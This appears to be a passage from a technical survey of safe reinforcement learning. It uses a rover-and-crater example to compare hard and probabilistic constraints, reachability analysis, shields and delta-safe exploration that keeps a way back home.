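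Version B is a counterexample. We can give each of its five state-action pairs a one-hot feature vector, which has a 1 in that pair's position and 0 elsewhere. The weights for Crater, in the order wait, go, walk, hurry, climb, are (0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.9). The feature vector for waiting is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the probability of Crater after waiting is 0. The same construction turns any finite MDP into a linear MDP, so linear MDPs include version A, which is not even communicating, as well as versions B and C.

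To be certain of avoiding the unsafe states, an agent needs, in each state it visits, an action that has zero probability of leading to them under the formula. Many linear MDPs have no such actions. Suppose that the features of every action are nonnegative and add up to one, so that its outcome is a mixture of d basic distributions. If each basic distribution gives the unsafe states a probability of at least ε, then so does every action, and the agent, like the rover in version C, cannot escape them. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, make a more careful claim than Shi and colleagues. They call guaranteeing safety with certainty "often too restrictive" for linear MDPs with unknown dynamics, and they look for sets of states in which an agent can stay with high probability.

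Shi and colleagues use linear mixture MDPs, where the features describe a whole transition from s through a to s′ and the learner has to find a single vector of d weights. But every finite MDP, including version C, also fits this model with one feature per transition. Unsafe states become avoidable because of a separate assumption, that the learner knows a safe route from the start, and not because of the change of model.

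If only actions can be unsafe, ergodicity is no obstacle to safety. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki et al., 2025) imposes a hard constraint on linear MDPs in which the learner knows a safe action for every state, so the learner can obey the constraint wherever it ends up.

### Hard limits, probabilities and averages

When no policy can meet a hard constraint, the operators must use a weaker one. The table applies four kinds of constraint to a rover that starts at Base in version C and always waits there.

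| Constraint | Requirement | Result for the waiting rover |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Never enter Crater | Broken with probability one |
| Probability over a run | Avoid Crater for N steps with probability at least 0.9 | Met for N up to 10 |
| Probability at each step | At any given step, be in Crater with probability at most 0.1 | Met at every step |
| Average cost | Spend at most a tenth of the time in Crater | Met, with a share of 1/11 |

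Hashimoto and colleagues use a constraint of the second kind. They look for a set of safe states such that, from each one, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, Base and Ridge form such a set for N = 10 but not for N = 11, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904 and 0.99¹¹ is about 0.895. For any ε below one, the rover fails this test if the mission is long enough.

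*Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) uses the third kind, which limits the probability of being in each state at each time. Its example is several autonomous vehicles searching a disaster area, where safety rules may limit how likely a vehicle is to be in a certain region at any moment. For the waiting rover, the probability of being in Crater rises from 0 towards 1/11 but never exceeds it. A limit of 1/11 therefore holds at every step even though almost every rover eventually falls in, because different rovers are in Crater at different times.

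Limits on probabilities also make it harder to compute a policy. Under a hard constraint, whether an action is acceptable in a state depends only on where it can lead, so one can work backwards from the last step. Under a limit on probabilities, whether the rover may hurry at Ridge also depends on how likely it is to be at Ridge and on the risks it takes elsewhere. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe point out that ordinary backward induction may produce a policy that breaks the limits, and that the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

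Constraints on expected cumulative cost are the most widely studied. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that such constraints allow a very high cost at one step if other steps cost less. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, describe an agent that stays one unit below the limit in every odd episode and exceeds it by one unit in every even episode. After 100 episodes the differences add up to zero, although the agent has broken the limit in half of them. Both teams therefore add up only the amounts above the limit.

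The word "hard" can mislead. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "zero (hard) constraint violation" for methods that satisfy the constraint in every episode, but the constraint limits only the expected cost of an episode. Suppose the operators allow an expected 0.5 steps in Crater per ten-step episode. The waiting rover in version C averages about 0.34 steps there, so it has zero violations in this sense, however many times it falls.

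The kinds of constraint are equivalent only in special cases. If costs cannot be negative, an expected total cost of zero means that the probability of the agent ever incurring a cost is zero. A long-run average cost of zero is a weaker requirement, because a rover in version B meets it even if it falls into Crater once, climbs out and then waits at Base for ever.

### How a hard constraint divides the safe states

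An agent that can avoid the unsafe states may lose the ability to return by doing so. Suppose version B has a fourth state, Plain, which is safe and lies on the far side of Crater. A climb out of Crater sometimes ends at Plain instead of Base, and a rover at Plain can either wait or go down into Crater. This MDP is communicating, but if the operators forbid Crater, no permitted route connects Plain with Base and Ridge. The rover can stay safe forever on either side, but it can never cross. With only the permitted actions, the MDP is multichain and its diameter is infinite.

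This does little harm to a rover that starts at Base, because Plain is out of reach and the operators can judge the rover by the best it could do on its own side. The harm is greater when the rover can still cross in one direction. Suppose there is also a safe track from Plain down to Base that is too steep to climb. A rover that takes the track to find out what Base is like can return through Crater only if the constraint is absent. If it starts at Plain without knowing which side gives the better rewards, the constrained rover faces the Heaven or Hell problem even though no state in the MDP is a trap, because the hard constraint makes permanent a mistake that the rover could otherwise have corrected.

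Shi and colleagues do not have to solve this problem, because their learner acts in episodes of H steps that all start in the same state s₁. A rover that took the track in one episode can stay at Plain in the next. Shi and colleagues measure regret against the best safe policy from s₁.

### Learning inside safe subgraphs

In this model, each transition from state s to state s′ under action a at step h has a cost c_h(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a limit c̄. The learner knows the limit and the rewards but not the costs, which it observes with noise. An action is unsafe in a state if it could lead to a transition whose cost exceeds c̄, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe.

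An action that stays within the limit now may still make a later violation unavoidable. Shi and colleagues give the example of an action at step 3 that is harmless in itself but leads to a state where every action ends in an unsafe state at step 5. The learner therefore has to plan with whole subgraphs. A policy's subgraph contains every state and action that has a positive probability of occurring when the learner follows the policy from s₁. The subgraph is safe if every transition in it stays within the limit.

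Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works as follows.

1. For an initial number of episodes, which grows roughly like the square root of the total number K, the learner stays inside a safe subgraph that it knows in advance.
2. Before each later episode, it fits the cost function to its observations by least squares and adds a margin for uncertainty. This gives a cautious estimate of the cost of every transition.
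3. It then works backwards from the last step. It keeps an action if the cautious estimate is within the limit for every possible next state and if it has also kept all those states for the next step. It keeps a state if at least one action remains there.
4. During the episode, it takes the kept action with the highest estimated value, including bonuses for uncertainty.

Even this learner meets the hard constraint only with high probability. For any chosen p, it obeys the limit at every step of every episode with probability at least 1 − p. The remaining probability p allows for noise that makes the cost estimates wrong.

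The algorithm must be given an initial safe subgraph and a list of the states that each action might lead to, though not their probabilities. Without the safe subgraph, the learner could not avoid unsafe states in its first episode. Other methods for safe exploration start from a known safe set for the same reason. Shi and colleagues argue that without the list, no safe learner can have sublinear regret. If the learner wrongly treats an action as dangerous, it never tries that action, which may be the best one. If it wrongly treats a dangerous action as safe, it will eventually enter an unsafe state.

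This is a lot to know. The rover in version B would have to be told that hurrying may end in Crater and that walking cannot. From this and the fact that Crater is unsafe, the rover could work out which actions are safe before taking a step.

#### Optimism with a cautious learner

Caution about costs conflicts with optimism about rewards, because the learner may exclude the best action merely for lack of data. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three bonuses to the usual one for uncertain values. The first favours actions whose immediate transitions have uncertain costs, and the second favours states from which later transitions have uncertain costs. Without the second, the learner might not take the best first action even if that action's exact cost were known, because it could lack the data to show that the states that follow are safe. The third depends on how uncertain the costs of the episode's first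 action are, since that action determines which states the learner can visit afterwards.

The usual proof for optimistic learners shows that the learner's estimate Vᵏ(s) is at least as high as the true optimal value V*(s) in every state. Regret is then at most the gap between the estimated value and the value the learner's policy achieves, and this gap shrinks as data accumulate. Shi and colleagues write that this argument relies on ergodicity and fails because different policies now visit different states. The more specific cause seems to be that the learner may have excluded states and actions that the best safe policy uses, and its estimates cover only what it has kept. In an episodic MDP without constraints, an estimate can be optimistic even in states the learner never reaches, because the learner can assign them the maximum value.

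They replace the single inequality with two. The first, Vᵏ(s) ≥ V*(s), still holds in any state that both the learner and the best safe policy can use. The second applies when the best safe policy uses a state s that the learner has not kept, and the learner has another state ŝ in its place. Then Vᵏ(ŝ) ≥ V*(s), because the bonuses make up for the difference between the two states. Every policy starts in s₁, so the first inequality holds there, which is enough for the regret bound.

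#### The regret bounds and the assumptions behind them

With d features, the regret of LSVI-NEW over K episodes is at most of the order of

d^(3/2) · H³ · √K / Δ,

up to logarithmic factors. The safety margin Δ is the limit c̄ minus the highest cost in the initial safe subgraph, minus an allowance for how much the cost of an action can vary with the next state. For any safe learner, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of

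max { dH√K / (16√2), H / (24Δ²) }.

They conclude that the dependence on Δ is necessary, but the lower bound only partly supports this. Its Δ term does not grow with the number of episodes K, whereas in the upper bound 1/Δ multiplies √K. A better algorithm might still have regret that hardly depends on Δ in the long run.

The proof of the second term compares two MDPs that differ in whether one action is safe, and shows that a learner must try this action about 1/(4Δ²) times to tell them apart. But a learner that obeyed the constraint could never try the action in the MDP where it is unsafe, and could only draw conclusions there from other actions.

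LSVI-NEW can do this because of an assumption called star convexity, which means that a continuous range of intermediate actions, whose features change in proportion, connects the known safe action to any other action. The learner can then move towards an untested action in small steps and stop when the cautious estimate reaches the limit. A further assumption is that actions with similar features have similar rewards and lead to similar later states.

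Xiong and colleagues point out that star convexity excludes finite MDPs with one-hot features. The rover has no action between walking and hurrying, so the guarantee covers none of its three versions. Roknilamouki and colleagues give an example from traffic: a car at a junction can safely wait for an oncoming car or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but nothing in between is safe. They replace star convexity with conditions that apply only near the known safe action and near the limit. Under these conditions, their learner has regret of order √K and, with high probability, never breaks the constraint. The result still requires a known safe action in every state. They also correct an error in an earlier proof for unsafe actions. Shi and colleagues had used the bound from that proof as their benchmark, but the correction adds only a logarithmic factor.

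### Learning without a known safe route

Xiong and colleagues assume only that some policy from the starting state avoids all unsafe states. They don't need an initial safe subgraph or a list of possible next states. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, also works backwards from the last step, but it treats a state as safe until it has evidence that the state is unsafe, and it treats a transition it has never observed as impossible. With high probability, the actions it permits therefore include all the safe ones, so the usual optimism argument works again.

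The learner does enter unsafe states. In an MDP with S states, the total amount by which it exceeds the safety limit over T steps is of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the bound on this total depends on T only through logarithmic factors.

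Wei and colleagues reach similar rates for linear MDPs in which every state has a safe action but the learner isn't told which one it is. They recommend that the learner try doubtful actions early, so that it can use what it learns about the dangers for most of its run. LSVI-NEW does the reverse in its initial phase.

The most recent work shows that a hard constraint can also make learning easier. In version B, hurrying is the only action at Base or Ridge with a random outcome. Once the rover has ruled it out, its remaining actions are deterministic, so a safe policy gets the same total reward on every run. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove that regret in such a case grows only like a power of log K, instead of √K. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic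 Regulator*, report a related effect for a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics. Their learner learns faster with the safety constraint than without it whenever the constraint affects the best controller.

The learner still has to find out which actions are unsafe, and Zuo and colleagues measure how hard this is. If an action's cost exceeds the limit by g, its difficulty is 1/g². If an action is unsafe only because it leads with probability p to a state without safe actions, its difficulty is that state's difficulty divided by p. Suppose a step in Crater costs 1 and the limit is ½. The difficulty is then 4 for Crater and 4/0.05 = 80 for hurrying. If hurrying slips one time in 1,000, its difficulty is 4,000. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the rover needs this many trials, and about four of them end in Crater at either slip rate. In version A, someone would have to lift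 the rover out after each fall before it could try again.

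## How does reachability analysis define safety?

Reachability analysis, a family of methods from control theory and formal verification, defines a state as safe if some policy that starts there never enters the unsafe set. A state can therefore be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, no policy can prevent the crash.

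*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a state as feasible if some policy keeps the agent safe from there forever. The set of all feasible states is called the maximum feasible region. It is also the largest safe invariant set, meaning the largest set of safe states in which the agent can remain forever by choosing suitable actions. The definition does not require the agent to be able to return to states it has left.

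### Deleting states that cannot stay safe

In a finite MDP, a short procedure finds the largest safe invariant set.

1. Start with all the states outside the unsafe set.
2. Delete every state in which each action has a positive probability of leaving the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

This is the marking procedure from the proof of unavoidability, except that it keeps track of the unmarked states. In versions A and B of the rover example, the procedure starts with {Base, Ridge}. Waiting keeps the rover at Base, and walking takes it from Ridge to Base, so both states remain. In version C, the first round deletes both states, so no safe invariant set exists.

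Deleting one state can also cause another to be deleted in a later round. If hurrying were the only action at Ridge in version A, the first round would delete Ridge, but Base would remain because the rover can wait there. If the rover could not wait at Base either, the second round would delete Base, because going to Ridge would leave the remaining set. *GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for computing such sets, proves that after i rounds the remaining states are exactly those from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps. In an infinite state space, the procedure may never finish.

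The acceptable actions are those that cannot lead out of the final set. Computing this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Versions A and B therefore give the same answer, although Crater is a trap only in version A. For the same reason, version C would still fail if the rover slipped only once in a billion steps.

### The smallest probability of failure

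A graded measure is the smallest probability φ(s) of ever entering the unsafe set from s. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow:

φ(s) = min over actions a of Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) φ(s′).

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives an equivalent recursion. The equation can have several solutions. In version A, φ = 0 at both Base and Ridge satisfies it, but so does φ = ½ at both, because waiting at Base only requires Base's value to equal itself. The true probability is the smallest solution. To find it, we set φ to 0 in every state outside the unsafe set and apply the equation repeatedly. After N rounds, φ_N(s) is the smallest probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps.

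In version C, φ_N is 1 − 0.99ᴺ at both Base and Ridge.

| Horizon N | Smallest probability of entering Crater |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.01 |
| 10 steps | 0.096 |
| 100 steps | 0.634 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99996 |
| No limit | 1 |

Without a time limit, φ is 1 whether the rover waits or hurries, so φ no longer helps the rover choose. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives a similar result for systems with continuous states: the probability of staying in a compact safe set forever is zero from every point exactly when the set contains no absorbing set. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains that if there is a region the system never leaves once it enters, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that region safely. In the variant of version A where hurrying is the only action at Ridge, that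 probability is 0.95, so φ(Ridge) is 0.05.

Operators who accept some risk can choose a tolerance α and treat all states with φ(s) ≤ α as safe. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) calls these states the maximal probabilistic safe set. With α = 0.05, the set includes Ridge in the variant just described.

### Preparing for the worst case

Control engineers often plan for the worst outcome instead of weighing outcomes by their probability. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a disturbance such as wind acts like an opponent who picks the most harmful value within known bounds. Let h(s) measure how badly a state violates the safety requirement, with h(s) = 0 if there is no violation. In discrete time, the safety value is

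V(s) = max { h(s), min over a of max over d of V(f(s, a, d)) },

where f(s, a, d) is the state that follows action a and disturbance d. V(s) is the worst violation on the agent's whole path if the agent acts as well as it can and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. As with φ, the smallest solution is the relevant one. The agent can stay safe for ever exactly when V(s) = 0, so a requirement on every future step becomes a condition on the starting state alone, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses the term "backward reachable set" for the states from which failure is inevitable under any policy, such as that of the car 30 metres from the wall.

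In the rover example, suppose the opponent can choose any outcome with positive probability, and h is 1 in Crater and 0 elsewhere. V is then 0 at Base and Ridge in versions A and B, and 1 at both in version C, which matches the deletion procedure. The two methods agree in any finite MDP, because a policy with any chance of entering an unsafe state can do so along some finite path, and the opponent can choose that path. The worst case and the probability differ only in states where some risk is unavoidable. In the variant of version A where hurrying is the rover's only action at Ridge, for example, φ(Ridge) is 0.05 but V(Ridge) is 1. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can be too conservative.

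Engineers traditionally compute V on a grid of states. The cost grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from samples instead, and one method in their survey handles lidar-based states with 112 dimensions. But standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas V takes a maximum, a mismatch that *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) sets out to resolve. The recursion for V also lacks a property called contraction, which guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a discount factor γ below 1. Without disturbances, one discounted version is

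V(s) = max { h(s), γ · min over a of V(s′) }.

If h is 1 in unsafe states, V(s) is now γᵏ, where k is the maximum number of steps the agent can delay the first violation. V is still zero only where the agent can avoid violations for ever. But in practice, distant dangers become hard to detect. With γ = 0.99, a violation inevitable after 1,000 steps gives V ≈ 0.00004, which a neural network could easily approximate as zero.

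### Enlarging the feasible region

A policy may be safe from only some of the feasible states. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's feasible region, the states from which that policy is safe, from the maximum feasible region, which contains all feasible states. Their algorithm, Feasible Policy Iteration, enlarges the policy's region in repeated rounds of three steps until it equals the maximum feasible region.

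1. Evaluate the reward and the safety of the current policy.
2. Identify the states from which this policy stays safe for ever.
3. Improve the policy. Inside the region the aim is more reward, and outside it the aim is a lower feasibility function, a measure of danger that is zero exactly in the policy's feasible states. One example is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.

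If hurrying always ended in Crater, a policy of waiting at Base and hurrying at Ridge would be safe only from Base. Since walking from Ridge leads to a state with a feasibility value of zero, step 3 would replace hurrying with walking, and the region would grow to {Base, Ridge}. Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that the policy converges to the best safe one. In their experiments, the method had no violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer than existing methods on high-dimensional ones. The proof assumes a deterministic MDP, which is why hurrying has a fixed outcome in this example.

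### Reaching a goal before failing

Version C fails every test that lasts for ever, but many tasks end. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, use a criterion called p-safety. A state is p-safe under a policy if the probability of entering the unsafe set U before reaching a set of goal states E is at most p. The process stops as soon as the agent reaches either set. The probability of failure under a policy π satisfies

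S(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ κ(s, a) + Σ_{s′ outside U and E} p(s′ | s, a) S(s′) ],

where κ(s, a) is the probability that action a leads straight into U.

Suppose the rover in version C has to fetch a sample from Ridge and bring it to Base. If it sets out at once and returns, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so Base is p-safe for p = 0.02. If it first waits ten steps, the probability of failure rises to about 0.11. Waiting is the safest policy when the only aim is to survive as long as possible, but it makes this task riskier.

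Mazumdar and colleagues argue against a fixed horizon because an agent can keep its risk within the limit over that horizon and still enter an unsafe state later. Measuring risk until the agent reaches a goal solves this problem only if the task ends at the goal. If the rover makes fifty independent trips, each with the 2% risk that 0.02-safety allows, it has about a 64% chance of falling into Crater at least once.

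They also assume that every policy reaches the goal or the unsafe set within a known number of steps. Versions A and B violate this assumption because the rover can wait at Base forever. It would then have no risk of failure, but it would never fetch the sample.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that when risk is limited, the best policy may have to change over time. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of ending the task. If the task ends, there is a 1% chance that the ending is unsafe and a 99% chance that it is the goal. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, so if it ever takes this action, however rarely, it keeps trying until the task ends, and its total risk is 1%. If the limit is 0.99%, no stationary policy can take the action. A policy that tries the action 43 times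 and then stops for good stays within the limit and reaches the goal with a probability of about 98%.

### Counting visits

Many algorithms limit the expected number of steps in the unsafe set instead of the probability of entering it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two are related. Let X be the number of steps the agent spends in the unsafe set during an episode. X is at least 1 in every run that enters the set and 0 in every other run, so

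P(the agent enters the set) ≤ E[X].

A limit of 0.05 on expected visits therefore keeps the probability of entry at or below 0.05. A limit of 1 or more does not restrict this probability. Limiting the probability of entry to 0.05 does not keep expected visits at or below 0.05, because one entry can lead to many visits. Suppose a rover in version B starts on Ridge, hurries once and then waits whenever it is at Base. It enters Crater with probability 0.05, but each fall lasts ten steps on average, so the expected number of steps in Crater is 0.5. In version A, the same policy has the same probability of entry, but the expected number of visits grows without limit as the episode gets longer.

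Chow and colleagues express a limit on the probability of entering the unsafe set as a limit on expected cost. They add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered the set, and they assign a cost of 1 to the first entry and 0 to everything else, so the expected cost equals the probability of entry. Once a rover has fallen in, the constraint gives it no reason to climb out or to avoid falling in again.

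The choice of feasibility function in Feasible Policy Iteration has a similar effect. In Crater, γᴺ is 1 whatever the rover does next, because the violation has already happened. Yang and colleagues also allow the feasibility function to be the discounted number of violations, which is lower if the rover climbs out sooner. They point out that both functions identify the same feasible region and lead to the same policy inside it. Only the second gives the agent an incentive to recover when it is outside the region.

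### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces the unacceptable ones. A classical shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the largest safe invariant set. In version B, it blocks only hurrying. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) credits classical shields with making every policy safe and never interfering with a policy that was already safe.

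They also prove that once the operators accept some risk, no shield can guarantee both that every policy stays within the limit and that acceptable policies are left alone. Suppose chance sends a rover to a northern or a southern ridge with equal probability, and that each ridge has a safe path and a shortcut that always ends in Crater. The operators allow a 50% risk of ending in Crater. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one ridge is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both always ends in Crater. When the rover proposes the northern shortcut, the shield has no information about what the rover would have done in the south. If the shield allows both shortcuts, some policies exceed the limit, and if it blocks either, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

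In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a shield while the agent is still learning. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then complete 100 safe steps with a probability of at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. Every 1,000 episodes, the program uses the agent's experience to estimate a range for each transition probability, then recomputes the shield assuming the worst values within these ranges.

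With exact probabilities, this rule is useful in version C. No action there meets the standard, but the rover can complete 100 safe steps with probability 0.366 if it walks from Ridge and 0.348 if it hurries, so the shield blocks hurrying. In version B, the rule is too lenient. A rover that hurries once and then waits at Base stays safe with probability 0.95, which just meets the standard, so the shield allows hurrying. But the shield doesn't count the risks the rover has already taken, so it allows hurrying again on every later trip, and after a hundred trips the rover has almost certainly fallen in.

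Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, running each configuration 100 times. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. In Gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

| Shield | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
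|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Looks 25 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Looks 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Looks 200 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield made the agent much safer in both environments, but only when its lookahead was long enough, and it considerably reduced the agent's reward. In Gravity, a shield with the true probabilities and the default settings led to a similar level of risk (4.5%) and more than twice the reward (19.86), so much of the reduction came from uncertainty about the environment.

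A cautious shield may block safe actions for lack of data, so at 5% of steps the agent takes a random action that the shield cannot block. When Brorholt and colleagues applied the shield to these random actions too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. The cautious estimates did not always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft simulation, the shield sometimes kept the agent on a mediocre but well-explored route because unfamiliar routes had a higher estimated risk.

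### Offering only safe actions

Designers can also make a shield unnecessary by giving the agent only actions that keep it in a safe invariant set. For the rover in version B, this would mean removing the option to hurry. Any policy would then be safe, including a random one.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, apply this idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a point and hover there. Each of the agent's actions selects a feedback controller from a table, and that controller then steers the quadcopter. The researchers ran four policies, ranging from the trained one to purely random choices, 40 times each, and no run ended unsafely. The random policy changed controllers 987 times per run, compared with about 27 for the trained policy, and earned a lower reward. Learning therefore affected how well the quadcopter flew, while its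 safety seemed to come from which controllers were in the table.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the results suggest. The proof constructs a separate invariant set for each controller, and these sets may differ. An agent that switches between controllers needs a single set that all of them preserve, because switching between individually stable controllers can make a system unstable. In the experiments, 40 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence.

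### Avoiding the unsafe state and getting home

All these methods check whether the agent can avoid the unsafe set, either forever or until it reaches a goal. Whether it can return home is a separate question, since an agent may be able to do both, only one, or neither.

| | The agent can get home | The agent cannot get home |
|---|---|---|
| **It can avoid the unsafe set for ever** | Ridge in version B | A harmless room behind a one-way door |
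| **It cannot avoid the unsafe set** | Crater in version B | Crater in version A |

An agent that goes through the one-way door can never return home, but it can stay in the room forever without breaking a constraint. Reachability analysis therefore counts the room as safe, whereas relative reachability, a measure of side effects, would penalise the agent for losing access to its home. A rover in Crater in version B has already violated the hard constraint, but it will get home with probability one if it keeps climbing.

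The computations also run in opposite directions. The one for avoiding danger starts with a large set and deletes states, while the one for reaching a target starts with the target and adds states from which the agent can get into the set. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) proves both procedures correct for games against an opponent. Crater in version B would never join the set of states that can reach Base in such a game, because the opponent could make every climb fail. Requiring success in the worst case and requiring it with probability one give the same answer for avoidance, but not for return. An agent that enters an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, whereas a rover that keeps climbing fails to return only if infinitely many climbs fail, which has probability zero.

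The answer to both questions can be yes even when the agent cannot do both things at once. Without the safe track, a rover at Plain, on the far side of Crater, can avoid Crater or get home, but not both. A p-safety test with Base as the goal would detect this, as long as it did not count waiting forever as a success.

The two criteria also need different information. Avoidance protects only against states the operators have listed as unsafe. If they forget to list a valley with walls too steep to climb, a shield will let the rover drive in. A rule that the rover must always be able to get home with at least some minimum probability, as for a δ-safe policy, could keep it out of the valley even if nobody had thought of that danger. But in version B, the same rule would let the rover fall into Crater any number of times.

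## How can an agent explore while keeping a way back?

An exploring agent does not yet know its environment, so a rule that it must always be able to return home has to specify how certain that return must be. Moldovan and Abbeel formalized this rule in 2012 and built an exploration algorithm on it. They based their idea of safety on how people learn to handle dangerous machines. A novice pilot of a model helicopter first lifts it barely off the ground and lands it, then goes a little higher on later attempts, but stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if the pilot shut it down.

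### Belief, recall and return

The agent has a belief β, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. Each MDP has its own fixed transition probabilities P. The belief may connect different states and actions, so a rover that sees a cliff from a distance learns what would happen there before it arrives. Moldovan and Abbeel consider such connections necessary in most cases. If the agent could learn about an action only by taking it, it would have no safe way to find out that the action is dangerous.

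The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploring policy π_o. At a random time T, the recall time, its operators call it back, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy π_r, whose only purpose is to reach s₀. Let R_P(s, π_r) be the probability that this policy reaches s₀ from state s in world P, and let S_T be the agent's state at the recall time. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

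E_β [ E_{π_o, P} [ R_P(S_T, π_r) ] ] ≥ δ.

The inner expectation averages over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled, and the outer one averages over the possible worlds. The operators choose the safety level δ. They could also set a fixed deadline, but Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step.

Suppose the rover knows it is in version A, where Crater is a trap. Its home is Base, and it follows "go, hurry". The best return policy is to walk back from Ridge, which always works, so the rover gets home unless it is in Crater when the recall comes.

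1. The recall comes after exactly t steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ.
2. After 2k steps, and also after 2k + 1 steps, the rover has hurried k times. It has stayed out of Crater with probability 0.95ᵏ.
3. Adding up both cases for every k gives (1 − γ)(1 + γ)(1 + 0.95γ² + (0.95γ²)² + …), so the chance of being able to return is (1 − γ²)/(1 − 0.95γ²).

The table compares this policy with one that hurries only on the first trip and then waits at Base. For that second policy, the chance is 1 − 0.05γ².

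| γ | Average steps before recall | Hurry on every trip | Hurry once, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Whether "go, hurry" is δ-safe thus depends heavily on how long the mission is likely to last. The definition is also weaker than Moldovan and Abbeel's informal description of it, which says that the operators could stop a δ-safe policy at any time and the agent would still return with probability δ. The formula instead averages over recall times. With γ = 0.9, "go, hurry" is 0.8-safe, although a rover recalled after 100 steps has only an 8% chance of getting home, because such late recalls are too rare to affect the average much.

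If the agent is certain that the MDP is finite and communicating, like version B, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, because the agent can eventually return to its home state by acting at random.

### Three definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and gave a counterexample to each.

Once some risk is acceptable, safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the agent takes that risk. The simplest safeguard would be to list safe states, or safe actions in each state, and let the agent choose freely among them, but such a list can't limit how often the agent takes a permitted risk. In the paper's counterexample, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one is 0.8-safe while the other repeats a risky action until it ends in a trap with probability one. The rover in version A has the same problem. If the operators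 choose δ = 0.9, it may hurry once but not on every trip of a long mission, whereas a list must either allow hurrying at Ridge every time or forbid it altogether.

A definition could also require only that each possible world have a return policy, which could differ between worlds. Suppose an agent can travel from S to B, and from B to either U or L. In one world, U leads back to S and L is a trap. In the other, L leads back and U is the trap. The agent considers both worlds equally likely. A return policy exists in each world, but the agent doesn't know which world it is in, and it can't leave a trap to try the other way. Whatever it does at B, it gets back to S with probability ½. In the formula for δ-safety, "there is a return policy" comes before the average over worlds, so the same policy must be used in all of them.

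*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a worst-case version of this requirement. A plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the known safe set under every model of the dynamics that the learner has not ruled out. As a result, the learner cannot discover safe policies that it could reach only by first trying something that might be unsafe.

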